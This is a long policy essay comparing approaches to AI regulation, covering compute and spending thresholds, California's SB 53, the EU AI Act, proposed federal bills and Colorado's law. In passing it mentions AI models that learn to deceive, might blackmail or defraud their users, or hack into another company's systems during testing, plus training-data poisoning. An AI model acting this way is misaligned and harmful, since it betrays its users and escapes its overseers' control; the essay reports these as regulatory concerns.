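Supporters of developer-level rules want the company that trains a model to look for dangerous abilities and deal with them before it sells access to anyone. A clinic that uses the model in a chatbot can check whether it identifies rashes correctly, but has no means of checking whether it could help someone make a virus more contagious, and no reason to try, because its patients will never ask. Yet if the model has that ability, so does every product that runs on it.

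Few companies could test and repair the most advanced AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count between five and ten American firms at this "frontier". Those firms hold the weights and the training records, and they employ the people who can change how a model behaves. If every clinic, recruiter and airline had to test the model instead, thousands of them would repeat the same job, most would do it badly, and one that found a fault could do little except stop using the model. A developer's repair reaches every customer, but so does its mistake. If an attacker plants harmful text in the training data, for example, a popular model could fail in many businesses at once.

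Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about models that learn during training to deceive people. They point out that a rule on how people use AI makes little sense against a system that might blackmail or defraud its own user. Such a rule also doesn't help much while a model is still in testing, which is when OpenAI's models broke into part of another company's systems in July 2026.

This case applies only to dangers that are present wherever the model is used. Whether a recruiter's chatbot discriminates depends heavily on the job, the applicants and the recruiter's instructions, so the developer can't settle the question by testing the model. The case also depends on developers being able to find dangerous abilities by testing, but general-purpose AI is hard to evaluate reliably, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues observed.

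A law of this kind has to specify which developers it covers. Legislators have mostly done this by measuring the computation used to build a model, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company's spending instead.

### Counting operations

Under a compute threshold, the law covers a model if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. American laws and bills mostly use 10^26. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach that total, and 25,000 such chips would need about four months.

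Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold.

SB 1047, the California bill that Ng criticised, set its threshold at 10^26 operations because its supporters expected the generation of models after GPT-4 to exceed it. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that level. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this proxy soon stopped tracking what it stood for, though they don't object to rough proxies in general, which the law uses all the time.

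In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and at coding, the skill most useful for hacking. A paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put o1-mini at about 100 billion weights, though that figure may be wrong. By the formula above, a model of that size would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly eleven times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, a large model released the same year. The formula leaves out the later stages of training, but observers put those at only 10 to 20 percent of the total. So o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold, although it could do things that worried the people who had set it.

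OpenAI's method also moved part of the computation from training to use. The same model does better when it runs longer on a question, but a training threshold does not count the extra computation. Other leading developers soon copied the approach.

The compute threshold will also cover too many models as computation gets cheaper and ordinary companies cross it. SB 1047's sponsors anticipated this and added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. A regulator could keep adjusting the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even expert updates would keep it useful, because compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of what a model can do.

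To harmonise a compute threshold, jurisdictions would have to agree on how to count training compute as well as on the number. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, restart a run that crashed, or let a model go on learning after release, and a legislature has to decide which of this computation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same threshold could count differently, so that the law covers a model in one state but not in the next. The risk is greater between continents, because the EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that countries and US states disagree on key definitions even where the broad outlines of their frontier rules are similar.

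If a law covered only models found to have a dangerous capability, such as being able to help make a bioweapon, developers would have a reason not to test for it. The public depends largely on developers' own tests to learn what their models can do.

### Counting money

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on companies instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. Spending changes more slowly than training methods, legislators without technical knowledge can understand it, and a high threshold exempts start-ups.

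They compare AI developers to banks. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators largely supervise the bank as a whole. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a pill does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. Much of what could go wrong at an AI company likewise does not come from any one model. A foreign government could steal the method for training a powerful model, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might also be tolerable separately but dangerous together, for instance if one can act on its own and the other contains unpublished facts about pathogens.

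A company-based law would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine models, and under a model-based disclosure law somebody has to decide which changes require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in whatever it is training, storing or selling, and that it report big decisions between these reports.

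The choice of trigger does not settle how strict the duties should be. They list options ranging from disclosure, through a chief risk officer and independent auditors, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, but they endorse only meaningful transparency.

A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be hard to hide. Dangerous abilities that become cheap to develop are a much harder problem. If dozens of companies could train a model that helps with a bioweapon for far less than $1 billion, the law would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they think society should then invest heavily in protecting its critical infrastructure.

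### Which rules burden developers more

Perault argued that rules on development would burden start-ups most. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that rules on use can be worse for developers, even though the duties fall on their customers. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like.

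The bill defined a decision very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An employer who asked a chatbot to help draft the job description might have needed one too. Businesses that face such paperwork buy less AI, or let only senior managers decide how to use it, and the developer loses sales and useful experiments.

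This is a fair warning about careless drafting but weak evidence about cost. HB 1709 never became law, so nobody has measured its effects. The employer in the example is a small business, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say the bill exempted small businesses that merely use AI. The criticism also applies only to new duties for listed uses, because enforcing existing law, as Perault prefers, requires no impact assessments.

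A better reply from supporters of application-focused rules is that a law on a handful of American companies does nothing about an open-weight model that someone else has already published, and does little for the job applicant whom a chatbot wrongly ranked 400th. Stoica's doubts about tests before release also apply to such a law. And if safety depends on the setting, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, the developer is often the wrong party to ask whether a model is safe.

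Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that safety often depends on the systems around a model, but they add that frontier developers are likely to build and control the most widely used of those systems. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind ChatGPT, provides the product and operates its filters. When a hospital builds its own assistant on a downloaded model, the hospital runs the product instead of the model's developer. The argument for placing duties on developers is therefore strongest where they also run the product, and where a model has abilities too dangerous to be acceptable in any setting.

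### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU has had rules for model developers since August 2025. A provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must generally keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations. They must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

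Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and others have signed. Only the European Commission enforces these rules. Providers don't need a licence before launching a model, but the Commission can act against it once it is on sale. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

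A gap in the incident-reporting duty shows how poorly the model rules fit a law about applications. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with an intended purpose and added the model rules after ChatGPT appeared. They kept a definition of "serious incident" that suits products, covering harms such as deaths and property damage. A model that hacks into a company's servers may cause no physical damage, so it may fall outside this definition. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. It is also unclear how far the duty covers models that developers use only internally and have never put on the EU market.

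The Act allows EU regulators to share what they learn from incident reports with their American counterparts. A common form for these reports would be a modest piece of harmonisation, and OpenAI itself has called for global standards on incident reporting.

### SB 53 and the state laws that resemble it

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, lets a company release a model without the state's permission, contrary to a common claim. The text, as reproduced by the legislation archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model, but no official has to approve the report.

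SB 53 combines the two kinds of trigger. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All such developers must publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must do more:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year;
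- publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Every covered developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires companies to publish the reports on their websites, whereas the AI Act requires them to send comparable information to regulators. A global developer therefore prepares much the same material for two audiences.

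Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as putting transparency first, to build the evidence for later rules. The quality of that evidence depends on the companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI satisfies the law with a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. For example, companies generally have to report the theft of a model's weights only if somebody is hurt.

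New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and gives a state agency some power to write detailed rules. Illinois has added independent audits. Bullock expects the audits to weaken over time, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and the state lacks the staff to oversee the arrangement.

California is moving beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order directed officials to recommend changes to existing law, and *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that it revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. In November the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.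 The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, however little computation went into it. That would move SB 53 closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's design.

SB 53 also includes a small provision for harmonisation. California may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then also meets California's reporting duty. This is close to mutual recognition, but the provision has no effect until a suitable federal rule exists.

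### Voluntary commitments and Amodei's plan

The federal government has so far relied mainly on agreements. In June 2026 President Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will need to audit against are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

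The government has also compelled a developer to act, using a law that was not written for AI models. Bullock recounts that on 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the danger justified the order, the company had no hearing and no published standard to meet. Relying on existing law does not guarantee that the government will leave models alone, and a new statute might give developers more protection than they have now.

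Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

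David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry was shaping rules to suit itself. This criticism has some merit, since Anthropic can afford outside testing more easily than a smaller rival, and its staff would probably help write the standards. But the waiting period would bind only companies that already have a much stronger model, and Anthropic is one of them.

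### Duties in exchange for preemption

In Congress, developer-level rules are now being negotiated together with proposals to override state AI laws. Many Republicans and technology companies want the override, many Democrats want binding duties on frontier developers, and neither side has been able to pass its own proposal alone.

The first detailed bargain came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the failed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He now accepted safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits every six months. Trahan accepted a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws it would have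 displaced, and the similarities are plain:

| | Who is covered | Deadline for incident reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
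| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| June 2026 draft | As SB 53, but only with revenue above $50 million | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |

The draft would have unified the rules on models but left state laws on the use and deployment of AI in place, the reverse of what Ng and Perault want. A developer would have had one set of American rules for training its models, while a recruiter in New York City would still have needed a bias audit. The boundary between model rules and application rules was also unclear, because a state law on chatbots may require changes to how a company trains them.

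Safety groups objected to the preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill would turn the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. Bullock thought the federal framework was the best anyone had proposed, but that the preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He would have accepted a draft in which federal audits, disclosure and incident reports replaced only the state laws on the same subjects.

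The sponsors moved in that direction on 23 July, when they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to two House committees. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could adjust the 10^26 threshold by regulation and would license the auditors (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions from Lori Trahan's office. His change of tone suggests that the earlier opposition had been much more to the preemption than to the duties.

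Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger version of the same trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This would come much closer to requiring government permission for a release, which people wrongly believe SB 53 does. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

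On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan changed the House side of the bargain. Her new summary of the FRONTIER Act replaces the bar on state obligations with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Developers would have the same minimum duties across the country but would still have to follow California's rules wherever they were stricter, which gives industry much less reason to accept the federal duties. Neither chamber has passed any of these bills, and any that Congress has not enacted when its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

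## The case for one AI law covering every sector

Supporters of a horizontal law think one statute should govern any chatbot whose mistakes could seriously harm someone, whether a recruiter or a clinic uses it. The EU's AI Act is the leading example, and Colorado passed a smaller law in 2024. There is little evidence yet about the results of either law, because the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

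### Why legislators wanted a single law

Some faults come from AI itself and appear in every industry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. A bank's model and a school's model can both have all of these faults. Under a single law, legislators can define "provider" or "high-risk" once, and a company that sells to both banks and schools can prepare one kind of technical file. If each regulator wrote its own rules, the company might need a different bias test for each customer.

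The United Kingdom has chosen to work through its existing regulators. Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case, explains in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* that the regulators for data, communications and competition each apply general principles in their own field. This is a problem for uses that fall outside every regulator's field. No agency checks an employer's software before purchase the way the Food and Drug Administration checks a medical device. The Omnibus also mentions tools that score applications for public permits and licences, where bias can shut whole groups out of a public service. Discrimination is already illegal in many of these settings, so the main thing missing is supervision.

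A horizontal law can also protect rights. Product-safety law is mainly about physical injury, and a hiring tool that rejects qualified women causes none. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), the AI Act began as a product-safety law, and the European Parliament added fundamental rights against pressure from the Commission. This later slowed the Act down because engineers have no agreed way to measure whether software treats job applicants fairly, as they have long had for a car's braking distance.

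The last reason is trade. Legislators based the Act on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows the EU to replace differing national rules that obstruct its internal market. Otherwise, 27 governments could each have passed an AI law, and a company that complied with Portugal's might have had to meet different requirements in Poland. The Act is therefore itself a large harmonisation project, but EU members share a legislature and a supreme court, while the United States, the EU and China do not. The trade argument matters less in China, which also plans a comprehensive law, because its AI rules are already national.

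Chun and colleagues see a drawback in this approach. A general law is coherent, but its abstract wording leaves someone else to work out what it requires in thousands of different situations. Rules from sector regulators become clear sooner, although they are more fragmented.

### New law or old law

The AI Act covers every sector, but its high-risk tier is application-focused, and the Omnibus ties that tier still more closely to use. AI inside a regulated product now counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent harm or its failure would endanger people or property, so a feature that only adds convenience normally does not count. A provider can also keep a system out of the tier, even if its use is listed as high-risk, by documenting why it poses no significant risk and registering it in an EU database.

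The tier regulates applications, as Ng wanted, but through a new statute instead of the existing laws that Perault preferred. The dispute over this part of the Act is therefore about whether a new statute adds enough to them to justify its cost.

### The missing European standards

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. If a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, one the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). In an article on the delay, Adam Leon Smith points out that proving compliance without such a standard is more complicated and expensive.

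In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives the revised deadline as August 2025, while the standards committee's slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

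They had tried to speed up a year earlier. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a draft could skip the formal vote if it did well in public consultation. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows how far the work had got by July 2026, three weeks before the high-risk duties were originally due to start:

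| Subject of the standard | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved, awaiting publication |
| Risk management; cybersecurity; logging; taxonomy | In public consultation |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review |
| Bias; data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

By late October all of these except quality management were still in development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that even after a standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it reflects the law before listing it.

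According to the committee's slides, the delay arose because the subject was difficult, participants from more than 20 countries had to agree, and many new experts had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas that had no established practice. A standards committee normally writes down what good engineers already do, but this one had to invent part of the practice first.

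Faster drafting may also make the process less open. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more transparency in how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards will settle much of what the Act means in practice, including how much bias is acceptable, so the public has good reason to want to know who is writing them.

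Laura Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards get too much of the blame, since companies can comply without them. In Caroli's view, the Act does need national authorities to operate, and many governments were late in appointing theirs. Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association of independent testing companies, told Euronews (2025) that many had missed the August 2025 deadline, and that until those governments acted, no testing company could gain the official status it needs to assess AI systems.

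Which delay matters more depends on the product. Among the Act's listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. The provider of a hiring chatbot assesses its own product, so it needs a standard to test against but no outside assessor. For AI in medical devices, a shortage of assessors could keep a finished product off the market. The Omnibus cites both delays as reasons for the postponement and concludes that keeping the original date risked significantly raising companies' costs.

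The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). The new law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It simplified registration and let more small companies use a lighter form of quality management, but kept most of the duties' content. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies not to treat the law as a broad pause.

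Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that keeping the content of the rules was a mistake. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and concludes that the EU has only gained time. The new dates are fixed, so unless legislators intervene again, the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

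### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 despite what he called "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law covered "high-risk" AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It would have required companies to carry out impact assessments and take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system unlawfully disadvantages people because of, for example, their race or sex.

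Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. After attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the law would drive companies away from the state. On 27 April 2026, a federal court blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

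By then a replacement was almost ready. A task force that Polis convened had spent six months on a new framework, according to the Colorado House Democrats, and legislators turned many of its recommendations into Senate Bill 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced the bill on 1 May and passed it by 34 to 1. The House passed it by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect.

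The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Only a few provisions, mainly those on the attorney general's power to write detailed rules, have the effective date of 14 May 2026 shown on the state's web page for the bill. Some of those rules are also due by 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the start.

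The new law is narrower than the old one but still applies across sectors. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. That includes a chatbot that ranks job applicants, but not a general-purpose chatbot, as long as its terms of use prohibit using it for such decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them.

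Before using a covered tool, a deployer must tell people about it. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it is known to fail.

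Colorado legislators dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Discrimination remains illegal under older state law. When a victim sues, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended or advertised. Contracts that shift either company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other are generally void.

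Under the new statute, the applicant ranked 400th would therefore have known that a machine was involved. The statute relies on existing law for the remedy, and it also defers to sectoral law in several fields. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are exempt, as are most decisions by health-care organisations under the federal privacy law HIPAA. Insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant, and lenders can use the notices that federal credit law requires if these contain the necessary information.

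Enforcement will be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing action. The legislature provided $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

### Unworkable or rushed

Critics of horizontal law can argue that the EU and Colorado both tried it and retreated. The Commission asked for standards more than three years before the high-risk duties were due, and none was ready in time. It is hard to write a single standard on bias that suits a bank, a school and a border post, and a regulator covering one field would have an easier job. Colorado dropped duties instead of postponing them again, and it exempted fields that already had rules. The difficulty of writing one set of rules for every field explains both choices better than a shortage of time does.

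But the critics' account does not explain why the EU kept nearly all of its requirements, or why sectoral laws have had the same trouble. Smith notes that most makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessment because some of their cybersecurity duties had no harmonised standards until 2025. Smith also cites the revision of a European cement standard, which has taken more than a decade even though cement is one product with well-understood chemistry. Late standards are a weakness of European product regulation in general, and sector-by-sector AI rules that depended on the same standards bodies would probably face delays too.

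These delays and the late appointment of national authorities support the view that legislators gave the AI Act too little time and too few standards. The late appointments were an administrative failure and are weak evidence about whether one law can cover every sector. But the delays and late appointments also make it less likely that another sixteen months will be enough for the listed uses.

Politics partly explains Colorado's repeal, so the repeal does not by itself show that the law was unworkable. Goodwin connects the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, which it also sees in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and in the EU's decision to delay.

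The number of sectors does not seem to have been the main problem. Colorado's new law still covers seven areas of life, and it passed almost unanimously. The duties that Colorado dropped and the EU delayed mostly require companies to look for harm and prevent it before anyone complains, which is difficult when there is no agreed way to measure fairness. A labour regulator that applied the same duties to hiring tools under existing law would also need a measure, though it could design one for hiring alone. If the EU postpones the duties again even though the standards are ready by December 2027, the critics' explanation will be much more convincing.

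## The case for letting national rules differ

Harmonising AI rules requires choosing which rule everyone should adopt. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, in *On the Shoulders of Others*, argue that governments can make this choice too early. A common rule saves effort once governments know what they want to achieve and how, but before then it can lock them into the wrong goal or an inefficient way of pursuing a good one.

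The two scholars compare lawmaking to business. A century ago the economist Joseph Schumpeter observed that a company can succeed by making a familiar product more cheaply or by inventing something new. Making things cheaply favours size and uniformity, but invention is irregular and hard to plan, so governments encourage it by letting many people try different things. If AI regulation is still at the stage of invention, the three jurisdictions should learn more by trying different approaches than by sharing one.

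In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, February 2026), Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that legislators who concentrate on biased or invented answers may be overlooking a worse problem. When steam trains were new, they write, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. Because waiting also shapes how a technology develops, they want governments to legislate with humility, keep collecting evidence, and change the rules when the evidence calls for it.

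They admit that this is difficult. Laws are hard to agree on, so they tend to stay in place even when new evidence counts against them. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* similarly argues that the EU's digital laws remain "frozen" at enactment despite their review clauses. An international rule would be even harder to change. The EU needed only its own institutions to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, but a rule shared by the United States, the EU and China could change only if all three agreed. Still, humility doesn't by itself require national rules to differ, because a common rule with an expiry date would also force governments to look at the evidence.

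A common rule can also spread the same mistake to every jurisdiction. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, almost certainly fell below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. If it had about 100 billion weights, it would have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 with about 17 trillion tokens of training text, only slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3. The EU's threshold therefore had a fair chance of covering a kind of model that the American one did not. If the EU had adopted the American threshold, such models would have escaped the stricter duties in both places.

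Differing rules protect people best when a bad rule hurts only people in the place that made it. If Texas regulates hiring chatbots badly, Texan applicants suffer, but other states can learn from the mistake. If one country lets a developer publish the weights of a model that helps people make a virus more contagious, anyone in the world can download them. Experimenting with rules is therefore safer for most applications than for the most dangerous models, which weakens the case for harmonising rules on applications but not on models.

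### What the three societies want

Experiments can't settle a disagreement about values. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises the legal scholar Anu Bradford's distinction between a market-driven American model of digital regulation, a state-centred Chinese one and a rights-based European one. These models conflict most obviously over speech. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, many Americans regarded the EU's rules on moderating online content as an affront to the First Amendment. China's filing rules give the state far more control over what a chatbot may say than the United States or the EU would accept.

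EU data-protection law restricts the use of personal data to train models, and US federal law has no general equivalent. The EU, the United States and China also differ on state power, as China's security assessments and the EU's ban on social scoring show. A single rule on privacy or state power would impose one society's choice on the other two.

Crum thinks people exaggerate the contrast. Every government has to weigh innovation against harm, and the EU often has commercial motives too. The sides also shift. In February 2025, all EU members and China supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a Paris summit, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

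### Regulation as a game between governments and companies

In their 2025 article *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold ask what will happen, regardless of whether harmonisation is desirable. They describe regulation as a three-step game, starting with a single government that ignores what others do.

A government first regulates conduct on its own territory, where enforcement is easiest. A company that finds the rule costly can then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a laxer country and keep serving the same customers. Many digital services can move easily, unlike a car factory. Google, for instance, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and offered the service in Europe as well. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. Congress extended US law in this way in 2018,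 after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe.

Lancieri and colleagues then let the players influence one another. A company can reward a country for lax rules by bringing it jobs and exports, as technology firms did in Ireland. A government can also write rules that favour its own industry. When several governments extend their laws abroad, companies lose economies of scale, because they have to study each law, adapt their products and sometimes run separate regional services. The outcome depends mainly on how far governments' wishes diverge and how much scale matters to the industry:

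| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection in the United States and Europe |
| Harmonisation | Differences are costly, and governments can bridge them | Competition policy after the fall of the Soviet Union |
| One jurisdiction's rule spreads | Scale matters, and other governments have no strong preference | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers for iPhones |
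| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content rules that led Google and Meta to withdraw services from several countries |

AI developers need enormous scale, which favours harmonisation. But governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and Lancieri and colleagues judge that this will outweigh the savings from common rules. They predict fragmentation with occasional, brief cooperation. As lost scale makes models worse or more expensive, they expect countries with similar interests to form blocs. The United States and Europe might align some rules, for example, partly to make isolation more damaging to China. Lancieri and colleagues would expect global harmonisation only if views changed broadly, such as through a consensus that AI threatens humanity as nuclear weapons do.

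The forecast follows from its premises, but the decisive premise, that security will outweigh scale, is a judgement. The forecast is also hard to refute, since almost any future will contain some fragmentation and some cooperation. A later proposal fits the forecast well because it would create a bloc. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a US-led forum that would make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules.

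The article only partly supports letting national rules differ. It treats several local regimes as the good outcome in a divided world, but finds that outright fragmentation has ambiguous effects on welfare.

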